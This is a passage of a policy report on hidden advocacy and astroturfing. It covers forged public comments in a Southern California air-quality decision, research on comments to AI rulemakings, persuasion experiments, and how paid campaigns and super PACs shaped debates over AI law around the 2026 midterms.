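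District staff had doubts about the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written, and that several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them.

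Three disowned letters show that something went wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because fewer than 3% of the people contacted replied, and someone who has just discovered a forged letter may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

AI's role is even less certain. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the *Los Angeles Times* story, attributes the comments to AI in its headline, but its text notes that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger later denied to the *Times* and Takemura that CiviClick had used AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of that denial. No one has published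 evidence that settles the question. The forgery allegation does not depend on whether AI was used, because a letter that the named sender never approved is just as false if a person wrote it.

The campaign's funder is also unknown. Klink did not tell the *Times* who had paid or what the campaign cost. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, so the gas industry is a plausible sponsor, but property and business groups also opposed them, and Klink runs a separate firm.

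Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The district's spokeswoman could not say whether they had. The board was under other pressure. Klink said that almost 40 local governments had objected, and the region's top federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new equipment. But two changed votes would have passed the rules, so the emails could have decided the outcome even if they were not the main reason for it.

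In March 2026, a group of state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to find out who was behind the comments, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No authority had opened a formal investigation when Takemura's article appeared.

Similar complaints have come from other places, including the Bay Area, where ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent the emails against air-quality rules that carried their names. The campaign had used Speak4, another company that promotes its AI tools. Newspapers that ran a *Los Angeles Times* commentary on the subject received a correction (Star-Telegram, *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*) because the Common Sense Coalition, which is unconnected with Common Sense Media, says its Bay Area campaign did not use AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to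 Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) linked oil money to the area's fight over heat pumps. By then, regulators had recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes.

SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials receiving floods of apparently fake messages against renewable energy. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) describes a related case in Knoxville, Tennessee, where residents had turned against Flock's licence-plate cameras. The company got help from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a nonprofit that uses AI to rally public support and that critics accuse of astroturfing.

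### Who comments on AI rules

None of these cases concerned a rule about AI itself. The best evidence on who comments on AI rules comes from Tran and colleagues, who examined 40 federal requests for comment that were closely related to AI and led to a government response. The agencies received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were probably too short to contain much substance, about four fifths of them from individuals, and then dropped near-identical messages from mass campaigns. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other type of commenter.

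Comments to the agencies from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms making general assertions and associations supplying the legal argument.

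More than half of the organisations that commented cited their own work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for over half of these citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear that AI companies capture regulators by controlling the evidence. Their measure has limits, though, because a company may give an agency valuable information about how its system works internally without citing anything, and companies can also lobby privately.

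The study could also miss hidden advocacy because the researchers classified commenters by the organisation named on the comment. A front group would count as civil society, and a professor with an undisclosed industry grant would count as a university commenter. The researchers also removed short and duplicated comments, the kind that lead generators produce. Their findings therefore describe the serious, signed part of the debate over AI rules and do not show how much of the rest was genuine.

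### Do mass comments change rules?

Tran and colleagues cite evidence that mass comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final federal rules. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Susan Webb Yackee and other political scientists have found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence.

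Even when an agency responds directly to a comment, the comment may have had little effect on the rule. A study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment did not change the binding text. Agencies seem to mention such comments largely to show a court that they considered them.

This makes a large fake campaign look like a poor use of money in a federal rulemaking, unless its purpose is cover or delay. The net neutrality case fits this pattern, since the FCC repealed the rules as its chairman had planned. But the research mostly concerns expert staff who must justify a rule in writing. A part-time local board that usually gets four or five comments, votes in public and includes elected politicians is much easier to influence, and such boards have been studied far less. The southern California vote is the strongest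 reason to suspect that volume matters more at that level, though a single case with so many other pressures cannot prove it.

### Identity checks and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask the supposed senders whether they wrote the comments. This needs no new law and puts no burden on people before they comment, but hardly anyone answers, as the southern California check showed. An agency can instead email each commenter a link and count only the comments confirmed by clicking it. This would have stopped most comments that used stolen names with the real person's email address. It would not stop a forger who supplied thousands of disposable addresses.

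Stronger checks, such as a login tied to an official identity document, would stop most of those as well. The southern California district has considered a secure comment portal but has not settled how strict it should be. Each extra step turns away some genuine participants. People without identity documents may be unable to comment, and employees who want to criticise their own industry may not dare to. A badly designed check could increase the share of organised comments, because a professional campaign can coach its supporters through registration, while someone with ten spare minutes may give up.

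The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) analyses a bill under which AI systems and robots would not count as a "person" entitled to comment, speak at hearings or request public records. The bill would also let agencies use AI-detection tools. The state Senate passed it 38 to 0, and cities and counties supported it. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that it would create barriers for the public without doing much about fraud.

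They have a point about the original text. It would not have covered the 2017 fakes, which were the work of people and simple software, and detection tools can wrongly flag someone who used AI to help write a sincere comment. Many people with disabilities rely on such help. In June 2026 the committee proposed amendments that would protect people's right to use AI in preparing their own comments and make it unlawful to pretend that a real person had taken part. The second change addresses the actual wrong, using someone's name without permission. The bill's author cited the southern California emails as AI-generated, which CiviClick disputes, but the amended version would apply to forged emails whether or not AI wrote them.

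Another approach is to reduce the influence of the number of comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies use software to group duplicate comments and let people request the removal of comments falsely submitted in their names. Caputo argues that agencies could now use AI to process large numbers of comments. If staff can quickly reduce 20,000 letters to the few arguments they contain, a flood of letters causes much less delay, and nobody has to prove their identity. The totals could still sway elected officials, so agencies would also have to stop presenting them as a measure of public opinion.

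All these checks verify the sender or sort the arguments. If a sponsor paid a firm to recruit willing letter writers and did not disclose its role to them or the board, the checks would not reveal the sponsor.

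## How much hidden advocacy changes what people think

A sponsor can pay for thousands of posts, comments or letters without changing anyone's mind. Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment on a complete hidden campaign, from payer to audience. But researchers have tested several of the parts: creators who mention politics in ordinary videos, invented commenters, websites that pose as grassroots groups, and campaign messages with and without an organisation's name. The results vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things.

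### Opinions, beliefs about others, and doubt

The most obvious effect is on a person's own opinion. A parent with no view on state AI laws might come to oppose them after watching a few videos.

A campaign can also change what someone believes about other people's opinions without changing their own. A reader who sees twenty hostile replies under an article about an AI bill may still support the bill but conclude that most people don't. This matters because people who are unsure of their own view tend to go along with the majority. Astroturfing works mainly by changing beliefs about what others think, so it can succeed with weak arguments if they seem to come from many people.

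The third effect is doubt. Someone who accepted that passive smoking is harmful might read an article by a funded expert and decide that the science is unsettled. Doubt suits a sponsor who benefits from delay, because people are less likely to demand action on a problem that experts still seem to dispute. A survey that measures only support for a policy can miss this doubt.

### The persuasion rate

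Suppose a campaign raises support for a policy by three percentage points. It could have been a weak message that reached everyone or a strong one that reached few people, and the result also depends on how many people already agreed. Economists therefore use the persuasion rate. Of the people who saw the message and were not already convinced, it is the share who changed their minds:

$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

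Here $y_T$ is the share of the targeted group that holds the sponsor's view afterwards, and $y_C$ is the same share in a comparison group. The terms $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group that saw the message, and $y_0$ is the share that would hold the view if nobody had seen the message.

In this invented example, an agency sends videos against state AI laws to 1,000 people, and half of them watch. Nobody in a similar comparison group sees the videos. Afterwards, 43% of the targeted group oppose state AI laws, against 40% of the comparison group. The persuasion rate is (0.43 − 0.40) ÷ (0.50 − 0) × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.10, or 10%. In other words, 500 people watched, 300 of them did not already oppose the laws, and 30 of those 300 changed their minds.

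The rate is a net figure, so a message that wins over 40 people and puts off 10 counts as having persuaded 30. It also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, such as votes. In many experiments, participants instead rate their agreement on a scale, and researchers report the change in standard deviations (SD). A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about 54% of it.

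### The 2024 creator experiment

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested the influence of creators in people's real social media feeds for five months. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and surveyed them in August 2024, before the November presidential election, and again in January 2025.

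An algorithm picked five new creators for each participant in the main groups from one of three pools of 20. One pool consisted of mostly apolitical creators who made videos about subjects such as food, fashion and celebrity news. The Better Internet Initiative (BII), a programme that pays creators to explain policy issues, had hired each of them to make about ten videos over a year on climate, democracy, the economy or health. These videos were non-partisan but leaned liberal. About 20% of what these creators posted during the experiment was political in a broad sense.

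The mostly political creators covered news and current affairs from a progressive, often partisan viewpoint, and 77% of their videos were political. The third pool was a placebo of comedians, travellers, musicians and others whose videos were almost entirely non-political. Two other groups followed no new creators. One received short summaries of the BII's themes by text and email every two weeks, and the other received nothing.

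Recommendations alone did not get people to watch much, and neither did an extra dollar for each account followed. The researchers therefore also offered some participants $20 for passing each of nine fortnightly quizzes on the creators' videos. The questions avoided politics so that the quizzes would not teach it. People offered the quizzes watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator, and the main results compare these groups, which began with about 360 people each.

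| Outcome | Mostly apolitical creators | Mostly political creators |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal policy views before the election, compared with the placebo group | +0.15 SD | +0.12 SD |
| The same, compared with people who received nothing | +0.05 SD, not significant | +0.03 SD, not significant |
| Liberal policy views in January, compared with the placebo group | No difference | No difference |
| Gave to a liberal cause in January, compared with 61% of people who received nothing | +13 points | +8 points |
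| The same, compared with the placebo group | +7 points | +3 points, not significant |

Adjusting for participants' characteristics lowers the pre-election effects in the top row to 0.11 and 0.10 SD. Each has a margin of error of about ±0.13 SD, so the true effects could be anywhere from about zero to about twice as large.

The gap between the two comparisons comes from the placebo group, which had moved almost 0.1 SD to the right by election time. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes made people spend more time on social media, where the politics were more conservative than this young and fairly liberal sample was used to. If so, progressive creators pulled their followers left while the extra scrolling pushed them right. The placebo comparison better measures the effect of the creators' videos because it holds the extra scrolling constant. But people who followed progressive creators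 for months still ended up with much the same policy views as people the researchers had left alone.

The effect on donations is stronger evidence. In January each participant divided $100 among up to two of ten nonprofits, and the researchers paid out 50 of these choices, selected at random. Following either kind of progressive creator raised giving to liberal causes relative to conservative ones by roughly 10 percentage points. The increase was largest for groups working on democracy and economic policy and negligible for climate groups, whose issue the creators discussed least. This pattern suggests that the videos' content caused the increase.

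If everyone is counted as reached, applying the formula above to the donation figures gives persuasion rates of about 33% for mostly apolitical creators and 22% for mostly political ones. An ordinary paid post would probably have a much lower rate, because the participants could earn up to $180 by watching carefully, and it cost them nothing to give away the researchers' money.

The mostly apolitical creators had about as much effect as the political ones with roughly a quarter as many political videos, so each video seems to have had a larger effect. Participants also rated these creators as more informative and trustworthy. This comparison is less certain than the main results because the researchers did not randomly vary how often a given creator talked about politics, and the two groups also differed in style and subject. But it suggests that Build American AI had good reason to start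 with creators who post about family life, whose followers would not be expecting politics.

Chmel and colleagues found no increase in followers' voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activity. A sponsor could therefore win followers' sympathy for its position this way without prompting them to call legislators.

The experiment did not test the effect of a single sponsored post, which reaches each follower once. Participants saw dozens of videos, and perhaps a dozen of these were political even in the mostly apolitical group. None of the issues was AI policy. The researchers also did not compare viewers who knew about a payment with viewers who did not, so the results cannot show whether hiding the payer makes a creator more persuasive.

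The BII's managers also co-wrote the paper, but they could not access the data, and the academics had published a detailed analysis plan in advance. The academics had planned to combine all three levels of incentive, but the researchers focused on the quiz groups after the other incentives produced much less viewing. This choice is reasonable, but the headline results therefore describe people who were paid to watch attentively.

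Other research is less encouraging for sponsors. Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long field experiment among college students that found no change in attitudes. They also describe a study of Instagram creators who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began, and whose most loyal followers then disengaged. A lifestyle creator paid to post about politics risks the same reaction, which would erode the trust that made the post worth buying.

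### Fake comments and fake grassroots websites

Experiments on comments measure more directly what people think others believe. In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) asked 393 Americans to read a blog post that either accepted or rejected the evidence for human-caused climate change. Below the post were ten comments from invented readers, either all supporting its argument or all opposing it. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 readers agreed with the post. They guessed about 64 when the comments supported it and 48 when the comments opposed it.

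Ten comments moved perceived support by 16 points, and people's own support for the post moved in the same direction, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Their beliefs about climate change moved less. Among people who read the post accepting the science, average acceptance was 3.41 on the five-point scale with supportive comments and 3.40 with hostile ones. Among those who read the post rejecting it, hostile comments raised acceptance from 2.99 to 3.19. On average, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that other people's comments affected their opinion of a blog post.

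Two experiments on pro-Russian comments found effects on all three outcomes. In *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, Zerback and Töpfl (2021) placed fake reader comments under online news items about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, the use of toxic gas in Syria and the manipulation of the 2016 US election. A few comments were enough to shift readers' view of public opinion in the intended direction.

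Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, exposed 2,353 people to pro-Russian comments on three issues and found that the comments could change opinions and make people less certain of them. They also tested inoculation, which warns people about a misleading tactic or argument before they meet it. The only one of three kinds of warning that worked rebutted the same arguments participants were about to read, and its effect soon wore off. The researchers concluded that warnings should be specific to the issue and repeated.

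Hidden campaigns seldom have such attentive readers. People in these experiments read the comments because researchers had put them there, whereas most people scroll past replies on a news site or on X. The researchers also controlled the whole thread, but in a real thread genuine commenters can disagree with the fake ones.

Fake grassroots groups can also make people less certain. In a 2011 experiment, people who used websites of fake grassroots groups that played down humans' role in global warming became more uncertain about its causes and about humans' part in it than people who used websites of genuine grassroots groups. The two kinds of site made different arguments, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the disguise. A company might have created as much doubt by publishing the same claims under its own name, although readers would probably have trusted them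 less.

### Does the messenger's name matter?

To find out whether a messenger adds anything, researchers need to keep the message the same and change who delivers it. Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can interest groups shape public opinion?* with 9,000 people in Germany and the United Kingdom. Participants saw arguments for either electric vehicle subsidies or a carbon tax, presented as plain information, a flyer or a video. Some versions named no organisation, while others came from Greenpeace or a broad coalition of groups.

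The messages raised support for subsidies but not for the carbon tax, which would have cost participants money. Naming Greenpeace or a coalition made no difference. Any effect the messages had seems to have come mainly from making people think the public supported the policy, which matches the results on comments. The messages did little to make the issue seem more important.

These campaigns were open, so the experiment did not directly test concealment, but it suggests that a well-known group's name adds less than groups assume. A list of coalition members, like the one RJ Reynolds's front group assembled, may also impress legislators more than the public, since Hartmann and colleagues note that observational studies consistently link large and diverse coalitions with getting policies adopted. But Greenpeace was arguing for policies that people would expect it to support. An oil company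 arguing against them might lose more by giving its name. Pfau and colleagues tested a situation closer to this in a 2007 experiment on corporate front groups.

The messenger may have mattered a great deal in an experiment by Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), *Foreign influencer operations*. They built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included real videos by creators who praise China, others included videos from Chinese state media, and the rest had only non-political entertainment. The creators' videos made people more favourable to China and its economy and political system, while state media made them less favourable, even though everyone had been told beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government.

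This is what one would expect if people discount a message from an obvious sponsor, but the two sets of videos also differed in content. The most effective creator videos tended to be about how advanced China's economy is. The creators also may not have been hired. Incerti and colleagues estimate that the creators earned a median of $400 to $800 a month from their China videos, and they describe creators who promote a government's views for their own profit. Attitudes measured right after a four-minute session are also weak evidence of what people will think a month later.

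### Field studies that find little

Campaigns often have smaller effects when they reach people in ordinary life. In Junk and Rasmussen's *Are citizens responsive to interest groups?*, a Danish consumer organisation contacted a sample of more than 5,000 people before a real campaign about privacy risks in smart TVs and other connected devices went public. It sent some of them material from the campaign and others unrelated material. The researchers surveyed about 3,700 of them before and after.

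The conditions favoured the campaign because the consumer group was well known and trusted, the issue was new to most people and no party had taken a side. Even so, recipients did not become more worried about privacy or rate the issue as more important. They did say they would be more likely to check data protection when they next bought a product. Material sent jointly with an association of IT professionals worked less well than material from the consumer group alone, and factual messages worked better than personal stories. Sponsors who pay creators to tell personal stories expect the opposite, though a printed story from a stranger is a weak substitute for one from a creator people have followed for years.

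Earlier experiments had mixed results. Hartmann and colleagues review several, including an American one in which pro-immigration arguments mostly had no effect, whether one group made them or several. Repeated television advertisements on transgender discrimination shifted attitudes slightly, but similar advertisements on immigration did not. The successful campaigns tended to stress immediate personal risks or benefits. Incerti and colleagues cite a prominent study in which exposure to Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter had no discernible effect on attitudes or behaviour.

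How much people watched, whether they already had an opinion, and how soon researchers questioned them probably explain more of the difference between these results than whether the sponsor was hidden. The fake comments and the TikTok copy had the reader's attention, and the creator experiment paid for people's attention over months, whereas a leaflet or a stray post gets a few seconds.

### Messages about AI regulation and China

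Most people already accept that AI needs rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of seven countries in which support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, but still substantial, in South Africa and India. Support did not differ significantly by political ideology, but it was higher among people who saw AI as risky or knew more about it.

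In terms of the persuasion rate, groups that want stricter rules have few people left to convince that AI needs regulating, while opponents of regulation have many to convince that it doesn't. But people who support regulation can still disagree about who should write the rules and how strict they should be. Leading the Future asks for one national standard, which people can favour and still want AI regulated.

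An experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, suggests that a message can weaken support for regulation without mentioning a law. They showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI. These messages resemble the early phase of Build American AI's creator campaign, which simply praised American AI. However, participants saw them in a survey, not from a creator they followed.

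Researchers tested competing political narratives about AI and work in several countries. They found that the narratives changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but also made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions.

The race with China is the industry network's most distinctive argument, but there is little evidence that it works. In a survey experiment reported in 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, tested several messages about a US–China arms race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of them did little to change Americans' views. The one message with a clear effect weakened support for racing, with a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment took place well before ChatGPT, and people may respond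 differently now that AI is part of their lives and politicians often talk about a race.

Recent surveys have found support for both sides of the argument. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public's view broadly matches the White House's description of a race for AI dominance. Men and older people rated American leadership as especially important. But when voters had to choose in an April 2026 poll, most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents.

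People can want both a lead over China in AI and rules on AI, so a sponsor gains by mentioning the lead but not what the rules would do. The script in which a creator had "just learned" about China's plans did this. A poll that spells out the trade-off measures opinion under conditions that a hidden campaign would try to avoid.

The consultancy Engagious tested arguments on AI regulation in two rounds and found that the China argument appealed to a narrower group. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, obtaining chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if the US restrained itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of those men, however, supported a binding international agreement, which would be much stronger regulation than anything the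 industry network has asked for.

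## How hidden advocacy could change AI law

A shift in public opinion is worth paying for only if it changes what lawmakers do. A hidden campaign could influence lawmakers by persuading voters, making a position politically risky, changing which question lawmakers debate, misleading them about what constituents want, or discrediting the other side. No study has traced the influence of a hidden campaign on AI from its audience to a law. The 2026 midterms and the fight over preemption provide a partial test, mostly through campaigns whose sponsors were public.

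### What makes AI safety law easy or hard to influence

Many disputes over AI safety concern details that few voters have considered, such as whether a company should have 15 days or 72 hours to report a serious incident. Even people who firmly want AI regulated may have no view on that, and legislators may need expert advice to judge it. But independent experts are scarce because AI companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced systems and fund the research of others.

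A few companies also have far more at stake than any individual voter. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is about 0.004% of that, so a company of this size can afford a campaign that has only a small chance of changing one clause of a law.

Deception is more useful when lawmakers decide quickly. Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to a budget bill in the summer of 2025 and to a defence bill that December, and a misleading campaign during such negotiations could work even if reporters exposed it a month later. A campaign may also need to convince only one person, since the final decision sometimes rests with a governor. Lehane told Politico that governors' offices are "where the proverbial buck stops", and that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and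 New York laws through the two governors. OpenAI lobbied under its own name, but a hidden campaign could target a governor too.

Strong public concern about AI is the main obstacle to changing the law through hidden advocacy. It makes opposing all AI rules risky for a politician, but it does much less to protect a technical clause that voters never hear about.

### What voters wanted in 2026

Public concern is clearest over data centres. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed building them in their communities, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. On November 3, voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) showed that most Republicans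 also opposed having one nearby, although they still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

Votes against data centres do not show support for AI safety laws, because people who opposed local construction told Gallup that they were mainly worried about the environment and their quality of life. Surveys on regulation itself find strong support for rules, but their questions differ too much to show how that support has changed. GovAI's 2019 experiment asked about investing in military AI, while Change Research's April 2026 poll made voters choose between stricter rules and a lead over China.

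Pollsters also disagree about how much AI mattered in November. In NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results can be right, because a voter who is asked only about AI may call it a major factor, then choose the cost of living from a list of issues. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centres among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

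### Moving voters

The difference between 56% and 1% matters a lot to a sponsor who hopes to win elections by changing opinions. Suppose a hidden campaign targets a House race with 300,000 voters. If 30,000 people watch its videos, half already agree, and 10% of the rest are persuaded, then 1,500 people change their minds about AI regulation. If 56% of them also switched candidates over the issue, the campaign would move 840 votes and change the margin by 1,680. If only 1% did, it would move 15 votes. Neither poll measured whether people would switch, and many who call an issue important would vote for the same party regardless, so 840 is probably far too high. Even 840 switched votes would decide only a very close race.

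The super PACs' advertisements provide a real test of paid advocacy, though their sponsorship is disclosed. They name the committee that paid, and voters can look up its donors unless the money came through a nonprofit. The ads are still relevant because they had the same aims as the hidden campaigns, and the industry's ads came from the network that paid the lifestyle creators. If millions of dollars of repeated advertising could not swing close races, a few videos about family life and AI probably could not either. The comparison is imperfect because opponents can attack a sponsor they can see.

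AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, according to Gage, who used Transformer's figures as of November 6. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this and the industry's side $27.9 million. Stan gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from Molly White's tracker, which may count a different set of committees. Both totals predate the post-election reports that were due on December 3. Gage's guide gives these results for the general election:

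| Group | What it wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | One light national law | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mainly in safe seats |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Backs Republicans who favour AI | Lost three Senate races after spending about $2 million |
| Public First network | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | To make AI industry money politically toxic | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

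Gage counts 11 defeats for the last two groups, but both opposed Jon Husted, the Ohio senator. Most of their targets were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so the national result contributed a lot to the groups' perfect record. Public First's results are more informative because it backed candidates in both parties with the same aim. Its candidates' party seems to have affected their results much more than its money did.

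The same problem affects a figure in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when the article was published, 13 had records that Newsweek classed as favouring rapid AI adoption. Unless the Republicans who kept their seats were less enthusiastic about AI, this doesn't show that voters punished those records.

South Carolina's Senate race shows how visible money can hurt the candidate it supports. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan, although Gage found only $3.2 million in FEC records. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran advertisements accusing her of caring more about the president's data centre than about living costs. Andrews won. The money may have done Graham little harm in such a bad year for Republicans,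 but a hidden sponsor would not have given Andrews that line of attack.

### Making a position costly to hold

A super PAC can influence Congress without changing many votes if politicians fear it will spend against them. White told Michigan Public before the June primaries that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that whichever side won would use its victories to threaten other candidates. The threat works only if the targeted candidate loses and other politicians believe the money was responsible.

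Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, seemed to show that its method worked in 2024, when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat and Fairshake claimed credit. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. Fairshake still pointed to victories in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White argues that much of the group's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, which is now weaker.

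The campaign against Alex Bores was the AI industry's attempt to do the same. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores in Manhattan's Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, more than two fifths of their total primary spending.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, the result Leading the Future had spent money to achieve. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and AI groups spent much more supporting Bores than opposing him. Before the vote, Michigan Public reported that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Bot Mutiny quotes Bores as saying afterwards that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI law could also look at Scott Wiener,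 who wrote California's SB 53 and won a seat in the House with Public First's support.

The industry's network then became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. It had also softened its message, as its endorsement of the New York law showed. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says that it will keep going and that 2028 will be the real test.

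Secrecy weakens this kind of pressure, because politicians cannot fear a sponsor they do not know about. A dark-money group can get around this by revealing its backers to politicians but not to voters. The pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, to which commentators had compared the AI super PACs, began hiding its own election spending in 2026, according to Sledge. After the midterms, AI donors have more reason to do the same.

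### Changing the question

An industry that would lose a debate over whether to regulate AI can try to shift the debate to whether companies should face fifty sets of state rules or one federal set. This helps the industry only if lawmakers take up the new question and answer it the way the industry wants. Supporters of federal preemption have had much more success getting lawmakers to consider the question than getting the answer they want.

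On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, which *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) interprets as a clear rejection of the ban. Technology companies and the White House's AI chief then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

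President Trump had endorsed the preemption attempt shortly after Nathan Leamer of Build American AI visited the White House. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that the defeat made Trump look weak and predicts that it would make him wary of such advice in future. Trump still warned states that December not to regulate AI. Six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

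In 2026 congressional supporters of a single national standard still pursued it, but they offered more in exchange. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years instead of ten. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

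In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors presented these as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The bill therefore combined the industry's argument with several of the requirements that states had adopted.

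Nothing shows that hidden advocacy brought this about. The patchwork argument appeared in open lobbying and labelled advertisements.

The new Congress may want even stricter rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns of an appetite for "heavy-handed" regulation but notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so deadlock is likely. The effect of deadlock has changed since 2025. When few states had AI laws, a campaign that only delayed legislation helped companies that wanted no rules. Now that California's law is in force and two more are about to take effect, delay in Congress leaves those laws standing.

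### Misleading lawmakers about what voters want

Fake letters and invented supporters are most useful when lawmakers have little other evidence of public opinion. The southern California air-quality board was in that position when it received the emails about gas appliances. Members of Congress can now check exit polls and dozens of ballot measures to see whether voters are worried about AI, so many letters claiming that nobody is worried would look odd.

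Public opinion on specific provisions is easier to misrepresent. Few legislators will see a poll of their own district on third-party audits, so fifty letters from local business owners could be a legislator's only apparent evidence of what constituents think. Those letters would matter if the legislator was undecided, cared about local opinion and could not quickly check the senders. No one has documented such a case on an AI safety bill.

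A sponsor can also persuade lawmakers that genuine constituents are fake. This is cheaper than inventing supporters, because the sponsor does not have to recruit anyone, and it harms the people accused.

### The claim that China funds opposition to data centres

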